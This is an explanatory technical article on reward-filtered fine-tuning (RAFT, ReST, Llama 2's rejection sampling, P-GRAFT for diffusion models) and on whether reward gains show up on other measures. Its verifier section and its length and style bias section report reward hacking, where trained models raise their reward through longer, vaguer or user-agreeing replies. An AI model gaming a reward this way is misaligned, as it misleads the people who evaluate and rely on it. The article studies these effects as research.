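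The reward comparison also calls for caution. PPO reached rewards of 2.08 and 2.16 with KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05, respectively, while RAFT reached 2.29 with K = 32 at temperature 1.0. The 8.7-hour run used a KL coefficient of 0.01. Dong and colleagues tuned PPO's KL coefficient and learning rate but left its generation settings at the software's defaults. The memory advantage follows from the design of the two methods and doesn't depend on this comparison.

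### Training one model on another's samples

Because RAFT trains on finished text, the text can come from a different model. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker model than LLaMA-7B. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own selected samples, and to 0.74 when it trained on the samples LLaMA-7B produced during a RAFT run with K = 32. The second result is close to the 0.77 at which LLaMA-7B started that run.

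The K-fold limit on how much a round of selection can raise an output's probability doesn't apply to samples from another model, because LLaMA-7B can generate good replies that GPT-Neo almost never writes. Unlike GPT-Neo, LLaMA-7B had already been trained on the preferred human-labelled replies, so part of the advantage of using its samples probably comes from that training rather than from its size.

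Meta did the same on a larger scale. It sampled answers only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. Meta left the study of this choice's effect to future work.

### What the variants change

Llama 2 also differs from RAFT, which keeps one reward model throughout. Meta trained five successive versions and kept collecting human comparisons, which it used to train better reward models. It used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then ran PPO on top of the resulting model.

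At first, each Llama 2 version learned only from samples of the version before it, much as in RAFT. When the third version became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems, Meta began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports considerable improvement but gives no figures. To deal with forgetting, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) runs the loop with best-of-32 until the reward levels off, then fine-tunes the original model on the selected samples from the whole run, using techniques that reduce forgetting.

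ReST (reinforced self-training), which Gulcehre and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes more use of each set of samples. According to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), an overview of training methods, the model generates a large dataset in a "Grow" step, and the developer trains the model on it in several "Improve" steps before generating again. The developer can raise the reward threshold at each Improve step, selecting several times from the same samples. The early tests were in machine translation.

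A simplified version called ReST-EM, from *Beyond Human Data* (2023), goes back to one Improve step per round and applies it to problems with checkable answers. The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. With a non-negative reward, the target is

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)

When r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. If the model solves a problem with probability s, each correct answer becomes 1/s times as likely, and the KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/s). This is 0.11 nats for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Best-of-8 with a reward model would give 1.20 nats for both if no replies tied.

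A verifier thus selects most strongly on the hardest problems, but only if the samples include a correct answer. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 32 samples will all be wrong. A problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct answers out of 32, so easy problems could dominate the training set. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, therefore keeps at most two successful runs per question.

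Other variants change the training loss. RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) chooses answers using the exponential acceptance rule from classical rejection sampling, then ranks them in pairs with the reward model. It trains on the pairs, so the language model also learns from the worse answer in each. Sessa and colleagues' BOND keeps best-of-K as its target but replaces the ordinary fine-tuning loss with one that fits the target more closely.

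In coding, the method can select individual steps instead of whole answers. A coding agent takes many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Ordinary filtering discards the entire run if the final program fails its tests. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, kept the failed runs and had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. They left harmful steps in the text the model reads but excluded them from the loss, so the model could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

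They trained a coding model with 32 billion parameters on runs from a stronger model and measured the share of SWE-bench Verified problems (real software issues with tests) that it solved:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, unfiltered | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps in failed runs excluded from the loss | 32.2% |

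Filtering whole runs, the usual method, gained 2.4 percentage points over unfiltered training, and filtering steps gained 3.7. Step filtering therefore did better by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it also had twice as many runs to learn from. In a comparison that used only failed runs and kept their number fixed, excluding harmful steps gained 1.1 points.

Claude's labels were unreliable. On 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones. Its labels helped on failed runs, but when they were applied to successful runs as well, the result fell to 29.4%, so using the tests alone worked better for those runs.

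### Where verifiers have replaced reward models

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, the filter for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers is usually a verifier, partly because of the risk of reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning, because it found that such models may be exploited at large scale. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build part of a fine-tuning set of about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others.

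Developers now often fine-tune a model on filtered samples to prepare it for reinforcement learning or to consolidate what it learned there. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of this for ByteDance's vision-language model. In each round, the developers collected correct answers from the latest reinforcement-learning model and added them to the training data for the next starting model. They used the same verifiers to compute rewards and to filter answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled four reasoning attempts per question, kept about a million examples that passed an answer check and two further filters, and used them to retrain the model from its pre-training checkpoint.

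The samples increasingly come from other models. In *Marathoner* (2026), the developers had Kimi K3 attempt software tasks, kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also uses Kimi K3, along with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to generate fine-tuning data. The loss is the same as in RAFT, but the model no longer learns from its own best samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) explains that GRPO can use the same verifiers to compute a reward instead of filtering samples.

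A verifier that returns only pass or fail can't rank two correct answers, so developers add other criteria. Zephyrus-R1's developers prefer runs with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter replies. Seed1.5-VL's developers use text patterns to remove endless repetition and overthinking.

A learned score can make finer distinctions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, trained a system to reason about a shopper's history before predicting the next product. The correct product was known, but there was no reference reasoning. They generated five explanations per case and scored each by how much it raised the log-probability that a frozen model assigned to the correct product. Because 94% of the explanations had a positive score, keeping the first positive one was little better than choosing at random.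 On a measure that gives more credit the higher the correct product ranks, the fully trained system scored 0.0587 with random selection, 0.0594 with the first positive explanation and 0.0746 with the highest-scoring one. Keeping the highest-scoring explanation was about 26% better than keeping the first positive one, although the paper's text gives 37.1%.

For code, there is weaker evidence that a learned filter adds much to simple rules. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6 Turbo on complete software repositories that a stronger model had written and that had passed rule-based checks. Training on 9,139 examples that an evaluator model had rated 8 or higher gave a benchmark score of 23.52, against 21.61 for a random selection of the same size. But training for longer on all 19,050 rule-checked examples gave a score of 24.75. In that run, the score swung from 21.15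 to 24.75 between two consecutive checkpoints, which is more than the evaluator's advantage of 1.9 points.

*RRC* (2026) still uses learned preference rewards for open-ended conversation, but for reinforcement learning rather than filtering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that little has been published on how to choose the prompts or the reward model for filtering. Public evidence is therefore much better for verifier-based filtering than for the preference-based kind that RAFT introduced, and it is hard to tell how many developers still use the preference-based kind for chat.

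## How is the method applied to a diffusion model?

A diffusion model goes through the same loop as a language model, in which the developer samples pictures, scores them, keeps the high-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on those. Its samples vary because of random starting noise instead of random token choices, and the developer can train on each kept picture at many noise levels.

### From a kept picture to a training example

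Anil and colleagues generated each candidate picture in 50 denoising steps and applied guidance, a common technique for making pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

To train on a picture that passed the filter, x₀, the code picks a random noise level t, draws fresh Gaussian noise ε and mixes the two:

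x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε, where σ_t² = 1 − α_t²

At α = 0.8, σ is 0.6 and the picture still dominates. At α = 0.1, σ is 0.995 and the mixture is almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the prompt and the noise level, and returns an estimate ε_θ of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, prompt, t)‖²

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the usual loss for training diffusion models. Reward-filtered fine-tuning keeps this loss and changes only the training pictures. In Stable Diffusion, x₀ is a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels after the last denoising step.

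Training takes little compute because each update uses only one noise level per image, no matter how many steps the sampler took. DDPO, by comparison, has to compute a gradient for every denoising step.

### Ranking without gradients

The developer uses the scores only to rank the pictures, so the scores can come from any source, including a person or a program that counts objects. By contrast, Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), needs a differentiable reward, so that software can calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each pixel would change the score. DRaFT propagates the gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to raise the score.

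Doing this for all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, so Clark and colleagues saved only the input to each step and recomputed the rest when needed. They also found that gradients could grow uncontrollably over the full chain, and that using only the last step gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation. On a reward for aesthetic quality, DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which, like fine-tuning on selected samples, doesn't use the reward's gradient.

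A gradient carries far more information than a ranking because it gives a separate number for every pixel, while picking the best of 20 pictures yields a single choice. But following the gradient can lead the model to pictures it would never have drawn before. In Clark and colleagues' aesthetic experiments, the pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical, though their scores were high.

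Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that filtering by rejection sampling works well only if the starting model already has a good chance of producing high-reward samples.

### Early versions

Lee and colleagues' method from February 2023 trained on weighted pictures. Uehara and colleagues write the general form of this loss as

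r(x₀) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, prompt, t)‖²

so a picture with twice the reward counts twice as much. The four invented pictures of green dogs had scores of 0.31, 0.28, 0.83 and 0.64. With these scores as weights, the street scene with two green dogs would receive 40% of the total weight, and the two pictures that got the dogs wrong would still receive 29% between them. Filtering removes those two completely. Weighting also depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding 1 to every score would raise the share of the two wrong pictures to 43% but would leave the ranking unchanged.

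Uehara and colleagues object that weighted training may struggle to produce samples better than those in its data, and that it needs a prompt for every picture if the model takes prompts. The second objection doesn't apply to developers who generate the pictures, because they already have the prompt for each one.

Lee and colleagues generated all their training pictures with the original model, as Clark and colleagues note, but Dong and colleagues generated new pictures in each round of RAFT. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA adapters, although they had updated all the weights of their language model. With adapters, a developer can weaken the fine-tuning afterwards by scaling down the adapter's weights. Clark and colleagues did this to blend the original and fine-tuned models.

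Dong and colleagues set the acceptance rate to 0.05, equivalent to keeping the best of 20 pictures. If they ranked the pictures separately for each prompt, the distribution of selected pictures in each round was 2.05 nats from the model's own distribution, compared with 1.20 nats for best-of-8.

Dong and colleagues tried two tasks. One was to improve the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates at a resolution of 256 × 256, which are poor even though the model was initially trained at that size. They used ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", and a reward model that predicts aesthetic quality without seeing the prompt. If the batch size they list means the same as in their language experiments, they generated 200 pictures in each round, kept 10 and trained on them for 100 iterations. RAFT took 8.4 minutes on one graphics card, and DDPO took 415 minutes to reach similar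 scores.

The other task was to make 512 × 512 pictures match their prompts better, with CLIP score as the reward. Dong and colleagues noticed that the model often followed the style in a prompt but ignored the objects. They listed a batch size of 1 and 800 iterations per round, which would mean training repeatedly on a single selected picture. They illustrated the result with example pictures rather than average scores, so this task gives little evidence of how reliably the method improves the match.

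### One score for many steps

A reward model gives one score to a picture that took dozens of denoising steps to make. Uehara and colleagues describe denoising as a chain of decisions in which only the last step receives a reward. A language model's reply also gets one score for many token choices, but the steps in a diffusion model do different kinds of work on the same picture, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the network on all of them.

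Early denoising steps tend to determine what is in a picture and where, and later ones add detail. In the green dogs example, training on all noise levels therefore teaches the network to reproduce both the smeared face and the arrangement that gave the picture its score.

Anil and colleagues measured how much each stage of sampling affects the score. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion v2 and scored them with VQAScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt from 0 to 1. They stopped the sampler at different points, finished each picture several times with different random noise, and calculated the variance of the resulting scores.

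| Steps completed | Average remaining variance | Share of the initial variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0193 | 100% |
| One quarter | 0.0080 | 41% |
| One half | 0.0039 | 20% |
| Three quarters | 0.0019 | 10% |

The first quarter of the steps thus determines more than half of the remaining variation in the score, and the last quarter determines about a tenth.

Dong and colleagues had suggested scoring partly denoised pictures and selecting among them, but left this for later work. One obstacle is that reward models learn from finished pictures. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem with models that steer the sampler while it runs. A developer can train such a model on noisy pictures, which rules out using existing models, or apply it to the diffusion network's prediction of the finished picture, which is blurry when a lot of noise remains.

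### How P-GRAFT works

Anil and colleagues avoid this problem in P-GRAFT, the partial version of GRAFT. They score the finished picture as usual, but assign its score to an earlier, partly denoised version. The developer first chooses a switching point, for example three quarters of the way through the sampling steps, and then:

1. Generates M pictures for each prompt and saves a copy of each latent at the switching point.
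2. Scores the finished pictures.
3. Keeps the saved latents whose finished pictures scored highest.
4. Adds more noise to these latents and trains the network only on noise levels between the switching point and pure noise.
5. Generates new pictures by running the fine-tuned network up to the switching point and the original network for the remaining steps.

With LoRA, the last step only requires turning off the adapter partway through. The fourth needs a change to the usual training code, which expects a finished picture. The saved latent already contains some noise, so the code adds only as much as it needs to reach the chosen level. The network's job is still to estimate all the noise between its input and the finished picture, so the code calculates the correct answer from the finished latent x₀, which it must also save:

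ε′ = (x_t − α_t · x₀) / σ_t

As in ordinary filtering, selection reweights each latent by its chance of acceptance. For a diffusion model, that chance is an average over all the images the sampler could produce from that latent.

Suppose that half of all partly denoised latents have layout A and half have layout B. The filter accepts 60% of pictures finished from A and 20% of those finished from B, so 40% pass overall. Among the accepted latents, A is three times as common as B. If the fine-tuned network reproduces this ratio and the original network finishes the pictures, 75% of the pictures will have layout A, 25% will have layout B, and 50% overall will pass the filter. Ordinary filtering with a perfect fit would raise the pass rate to 100%, because it selects the finished pictures themselves.

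P-GRAFT therefore aims for a smaller improvement than GRAFT. It would change nothing if the latent at the switching point had no influence on the score, and it would have the same target as GRAFT if that latent fully determined the score. Any advantage over GRAFT must come from the network learning its easier task more accurately.

### The bias–variance argument

Anil and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between variance and bias. An earlier switching point increases the variance because the same latent can still turn into a good or a bad picture, so its score depends partly on chance in the later steps. They prove that the average remaining variance of the score can never be lower at a noisier point, because a noisier latent contains no information about the final picture that the cleaner latent after it lacks. They assume a sampler that adds random noise along the way, since otherwise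 each latent could lead to only one picture.

Bias here means the error a network makes because its target is hard to learn. At every noise level, a diffusion model has to learn the score function, which gives the direction in which the probability density of noisy pictures rises fastest. (This function is unrelated to the reward model's scores.) It is −x for pure Gaussian noise but can be extremely complicated for nearly finished pictures.

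To compare the two, Anil and colleagues define H(s, t) as the average squared difference between the true score function and −x, added up over the noise levels from s to t. Time 0 is a finished picture and T is the end of the noising process. They prove that

H(t, T) ≤ e^(−2t) / (1 − e^(−2t)) · H(0, t)

At t = 1, when the picture's contribution to the mixture has shrunk to 37% of its original size, the total difference over all noisier levels is at most 16% of the total over the cleaner ones. At t = 2, the bound falls to 1.9%. The target at the noisier steps is therefore much closer to a simple function.

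The theorem supports the claim that these steps are easier to learn, but it doesn't measure the network's actual errors. It also compares the target with Gaussian noise, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that already models pictures well and only has to learn how selection changed their distribution. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether stopping early helps and where to stop.

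### The text-to-image experiment

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, a test of how well models follow prompts. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and kept the 10 with the highest VQAScore for each. They then trained LoRA adapters for 10 passes over the 16,000 selected pictures. All the pictures came from the original model, so this was a single round of selection, unlike RAFT's repeated rounds.

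The table gives the average VQAScore, multiplied by 100, on the training prompts and on two sets of prompts not used in training. P-GRAFT's percentages are the share of sampling steps, counted from pure noise, that the fine-tuned network performs.

| Model | GenAI-Bench (training prompts) | T2I-CompBench++ (new prompts) | GenEval (new prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 66.87 | 69.20 | 73.49 |
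| SDXL-Base | 69.69 | 72.98 | 73.90 |
| DDPO | 65.70 | 68.03 | 72.13 |
| GRAFT | 70.51 | 75.69 | 79.85 |
| P-GRAFT, first 25% of steps | 69.46 | 74.51 | 79.44 |
| P-GRAFT, first 50% | 71.00 | 75.45 | 80.60 |
| P-GRAFT, first 75% | 71.94 | 76.12 | 80.96 |

GRAFT raised the score on the training prompts by 3.64 points, and the best version of P-GRAFT raised it by 5.07. Both scored higher than SDXL-Base, a newer model in the Stable Diffusion family. The gains were at least as large on new prompts, so the improvement wasn't limited to the scenes used in training. However, VQAScore was both the reward and the measure of success throughout, so we can't tell from these figures whether the pictures also improved in other respects.

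The results fit the trade-off. Fine-tuning only the first quarter of the steps, after which 41% of the score's variance was still undetermined, did worse than GRAFT. Fine-tuning the first three quarters did best.

The size of P-GRAFT's advantage over GRAFT is less certain. It was 1.43 points on GenAI-Bench in the main experiment. When Anil and colleagues varied the size of the adapters, the scores of otherwise identical P-GRAFT runs differed by up to 0.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation between training runs. In a second experiment, they trained on the best of 4 pictures for each of 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench++. The best P-GRAFT model scored 76.15 on that benchmark's held-out prompts and GRAFT scored 75.88, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

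Surprisingly, the GRAFT model from the second experiment scored 70.97 on the GenAI-Bench prompts, slightly more than the GRAFT model trained directly on those prompts. Anil and colleagues generated only 22,400 pictures for the second experiment's model, compared with 160,000 for the other. A wider range of prompts may have made up for weaker selection, although the researchers also used a different sampler.

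Some of the improvement may come from guidance rather than selection. The training pictures were sampled with guidance, which makes them match their prompts better than the network's plain output does, so a model trained on them could improve even if the developer chose them at random. Anil and colleagues don't report a run with random selection. Stricter selection did help, though. In a separate set of GRAFT runs, in which the original model scored 66.32, keeping the top 25 of 100 pictures raised the score to 70.02, and keeping only the best one raised it to 71.20, even though that left far fewer pictures to train on.

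### The comparison with DDPO

DDPO scored lower than the model it started from. It used 16,000 generated pictures, a tenth as many as GRAFT, but GRAFT also did well with only 6,400. In that smaller run, GRAFT kept the best of 4 pictures and scored 69.41, compared with 66.32 for the original model. The run used 2,000 gradient calculations, compared with 100,000 for DDPO.

The larger GRAFT and P-GRAFT runs took a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues estimate that with 100 pictures per prompt, a P-GRAFT run takes nearly seven times as much computation as a typical DDPO run, and 93% of that goes into generating pictures. With 4 pictures per prompt, it takes about 30% as much as DDPO. Generating pictures is easier to spread across many processors than calculating gradients step by step.

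DDPO probably did poorly because of the large number of prompts. Its developers had tested it on at most 400, and Anil and colleagues cite earlier work in which it became unstable on larger sets. Dong and colleagues used only ten prompts, and DDPO worked well but slowly on them. Anil and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and a separate baseline for each prompt, which made training more stable but increased the reward only slightly. They did not test Flow-GRPO, so their results show only that filtering beat one older policy-gradient method on large prompt sets.

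### Using the fine-tuned network for the later steps

If the early steps matter most, a fine-tuned network should help less when the original network runs those steps and the fine-tuned one runs the rest. Anil and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the two networks. In these runs they kept the single best of 100 pictures, and the original model scored 66.32.

| Share of steps using the fine-tuned network | At the start (P-GRAFT) | At the end (reversed) |
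|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68.89 | 67.05 |
| 50% | 70.97 | 68.05 |
| 75% | 71.79 | 70.20 |
| 100% (GRAFT) | 71.20 | 71.20 |

Using the fine-tuned network for the first half of the steps gained 4.65 points, nearly as much as the 4.88 gained by using GRAFT throughout. Using it for the last half gained only 1.73. This agrees with the measured variance in the score, only about a fifth of which remains by the halfway point.

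The test doesn't show why P-GRAFT did better than GRAFT. P-GRAFT trains the network only on the noisier steps and leaves the last steps to the original network, and the improvement could come from either change or from both. Anil and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary GRAFT adapter trained on all noise levels and turned off for the last quarter of the steps. That comparison would help separate the two effects.

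### Use in released models

Clark and colleagues describe fine-tuning image models on collections curated for quality, such as LAION Aesthetics, as common practice. These collections contain existing pictures rather than samples from the model being fine-tuned.

It is less clear whether developers of current image and video models also filter their models' own samples, or at what stage of training. Language model developers often describe this in their technical reports, but there is much less public evidence for image and video models. The experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Anil and colleagues are research tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and v2, and neither paper documents the method's use in a commercial system.

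## In text, do gains in the learned reward show up on other measures?

RAFT's text experiments show some improvement on measures other than the reward used for selection. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the model's wording became more varied, and both GPT-4 and human raters preferred its replies to those of a model trained with PPO. But the raters never compared the RAFT model with the model it started from, and its longer replies may explain part of their preference. Later work, mostly on reinforcement learning, shows that the same steady rise in reward can accompany better or much worse results on other tasks, depending on the reward model.

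### What counts as evidence

The evidence below is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, based mainly on how likely each measure is to repeat the reward model's mistakes.

1. The same reward on new prompts. A gain here shows that the model learned something general instead of memorising its training replies. But if the reward model wrongly favours some feature, this test counts that feature as an improvement too.
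2. A different automated metric, such as the variety of words. It doesn't share the reward model's mistakes, but it is usually only loosely related to quality.
3. Another language model acting as judge. It can assess the whole reply, but it may have the same biases as the reward model.
4. Human judgement. This is what the reward model is supposed to predict, so it can expose the reward model's errors. However, people sometimes choose hastily, and presentation can sway them.
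5. Task accuracy, such as the share of maths problems solved or unit tests passed. A pleasing style can't raise it. It exists only for tasks with checkable answers, though.

### RAFT's automated measures

Dong and colleagues compared their main RAFT run (K = 32, temperature 1.0) with the starting model and with a PPO run that had a KL coefficient of 0.1.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO | RAFT |
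|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.772 | 2.077 | 2.294 |
| Perplexity on reference replies | 3.781 | 4.156 | 4.031 |
| MSTTR | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.611 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.258 |
| Unique-1 | 8,198 | 7,370 | 8,691 |
| Unique-2 | 110,759 | 102,437 | 123,576 |
| Average length | 145.4 | 127.8 | 156.2 |

RAFT's reward rose by 1.52 points on prompts that the language model had not trained on. But the reward model had seen at least some of those prompts, because Dong and colleagues added 6,275 pairs from the test portion of the dataset to its training data to make its scores on the test prompts more reliable. The result therefore shows that the language model generalised, but not how well the reward model judges unfamiliar prompts.

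Perplexity got worse after RAFT. Dong and colleagues treat it as a measure of fluency, but they calculated it on about 6,000 human-preferred replies from the dataset, not on the model's own output. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives each token of those replies, which fell from 26.4% to 24.8%. The starting model had just been fine-tuned on replies of this kind, so almost any further training would make it fit them less closely, even training that improved its own replies.

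GPT-Neo-2.7B's perplexity improved from 6.875 to 6.468 when RAFT trained it on its own selected samples. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because they hadn't first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies, as they had the larger model. The larger model's worse perplexity is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the fact that it scored better than PPO is equally weak evidence of more fluent writing.

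For a given reward, RAFT stayed closer to the reference replies than PPO did, at least when the reward exceeded about 1.85. Lowering PPO's KL coefficient to 0.05 raised its reward to 2.16 but worsened its perplexity to 4.469. Dong and colleagues note that PPO may be the better choice when a developer wants only a slight change to the model.

The diversity measures react to length in different ways. Unique-1 and Unique-2 count unique words and two-word sequences without dividing by the amount of text, so longer replies tend to raise them. RAFT's replies were 7% longer than the starting model's, and Unique-2 rose by 12%. Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 do divide by the amount of text, which favours short replies because words repeat more often as text grows. That may be why PPO, with the shortest replies, has the highest Distinct scores and the lowest Unique counts. (The paper gives no unit for length,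 and the averages exceed the 128-token limit on replies, so only the relative differences are informative.)

The mean segmented type–token ratio (MSTTR) is the fairest of these measures because it calculates the share of different words in segments of a fixed size, here 100 words. It rose only at temperature 1.0, and only slightly, from about 0.60 to 0.61. With K = 8, it fell to 0.588 at temperature 0.85 and to 0.581 at 0.7. The run with the highest reward, 2.33, used K = 32 at temperature 0.85 and finished with an MSTTR of 0.589, below that of the starting model. The gain in diversity therefore came from the sampling temperature, not from the higher reward.

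Runs with different KL penalties help separate the effect of length from other effects. All used K = 8 and temperature 1.0.

| KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity | MSTTR | Unique-2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.597 | 110,759 | 145.4 |
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.605 | 117,588 | 146.1 |
| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 0.605 | 114,788 | 140.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 0.605 | 117,263 | 149.3 |
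| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 0.604 | 114,647 | 142.2 |

With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.1, the reward more than doubled and both diversity measures in the table rose, while the replies became slightly shorter. RAFT can therefore increase this reward without making replies longer. A larger K didn't always lengthen them either. At temperature 0.85, raising K from 8 to 32 increased the reward and reduced the average length from 157.7 to 150.0.

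### The GPT-4 and human comparisons

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and seven people compare replies to 100 randomly chosen test prompts. The people did not know which model had written which reply. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and if each reply won once, the pair counted as a tie. The last column gives the difference in average reply length over the whole test set.

| RAFT (K = 32) against | GPT-4: win / lose / tie | People: win / lose / tie | RAFT (K = 32) replies longer by |
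|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 65 / 32 / 3 | 66 / 14 / 20 | 22% |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 44 / 32 / 24 | 25% |
| RAFT with K = 8 | 48 / 37 / 15 | 40 / 24 / 36 | 7% |

The model with the higher reward won every comparison, but some of the margins are small. If the human judges had chosen at random whenever they didn't call a tie, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five. A split at least as uneven as GPT-4's 48 to 37 would occur by chance even more often.

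GPT-4 and the human raters also disagreed about the two PPO models. The human raters liked PPO's replies much better with the smaller KL coefficient, which had also given the higher reward, while GPT-4 rated those replies slightly worse. With 100 prompts this disagreement could be noise, but it suggests that GPT-4 and the human raters were measuring slightly different things.

A more serious problem is that the table omits the starting model. RAFT's wins over PPO could mean that RAFT improved the model, or that PPO improved it less or even damaged it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1.52 points corresponds to an 82% chance that a person would prefer the RAFT reply to the starting model's. This figure is rough because the gap varies from prompt to prompt, and Dong and colleagues found that their reward model was overconfident when it predicted high probabilities. Nakano and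 colleagues' raters had compared a trained WebGPT model with its own baseline, but for RAFT, readers have to rely on the replies to seven prompts printed in the paper.

The RAFT model's replies look promising. Asked whether firefighting is "a good thing to work on", the starting model replies that it is confused and asks what the user means, while the RAFT model calls firefighting a rewarding career that helps people. Two of the starting model's seven replies stop in mid-sentence and none of RAFT's do, but seven examples can't show how often the replies improved.

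### Length and style bias

In all three comparisons, the winning model wrote longer replies. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length, but they also asked it to consider depth and level of detail, which longer replies tend to have. Their reward model could also have learned to favor longer replies, since the preferred replies in its training data are about 7% longer than the rejected ones. The KL runs show that length can't account for most of the reward gain over the starting model, but it may still be one reason the judges preferred RAFT to PPO.

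A reward model and a judge can therefore agree because they share a bias. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives an example from reinforcement learning. It compares how reward models of different sizes affect scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the trained model tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies, and its ArenaHard score also appeared to rise mainly because of length. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, reply length was much more stable, and the trained model had the best style-corrected ArenaHard score.

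Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such biases directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For jargon, for example, GPT-4o turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o also rewrote the plain version, so that the rewriting wouldn't give either reply an advantage. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

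The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the exaggerated version correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. The reward models' choices differed from people's most often on vagueness and jargon, while the language-model judges' choices differed most often on vagueness and length. If a reward model and a judge both prefer a vague reply, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that it is better.

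The pattern varied by feature. The reward models' preferences for lists and for replies that agreed with the user were close to people's. The language-model judges, however, chose replies that agreed with the user 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a judge can introduce a bias that the reward model lacks. Rewriting can change more than the intended feature, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding.

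Part of the bias probably comes from the training data. In a sample of the four reward models' training data, when only one of two replies used a list, people preferred that reply 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to reward the formatting even if people chose the reply for its content.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare replies from two language models and vote for one. According to the paper, some users may not read both replies carefully and instead judge by length, tone or formatting. Seven experts who rated pairs for a research paper may have been more careful, but they could still have favoured the more detailed reply.

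### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result?

Before training, a developer can test a reward model on a benchmark of replies whose quality is already known. RewardBench, the first widely used one, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tested reward models on several benchmarks and likewise concluded in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that the scores don't accurately predict how well a model trained with the reward model will perform.

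Work by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that RewardBench scores may not reflect improvements in a reward model that could matter a great deal in training. To reduce bias, they fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected reply had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their average RewardBench score barely changed.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. The prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. Most come from real users and had not been published before.
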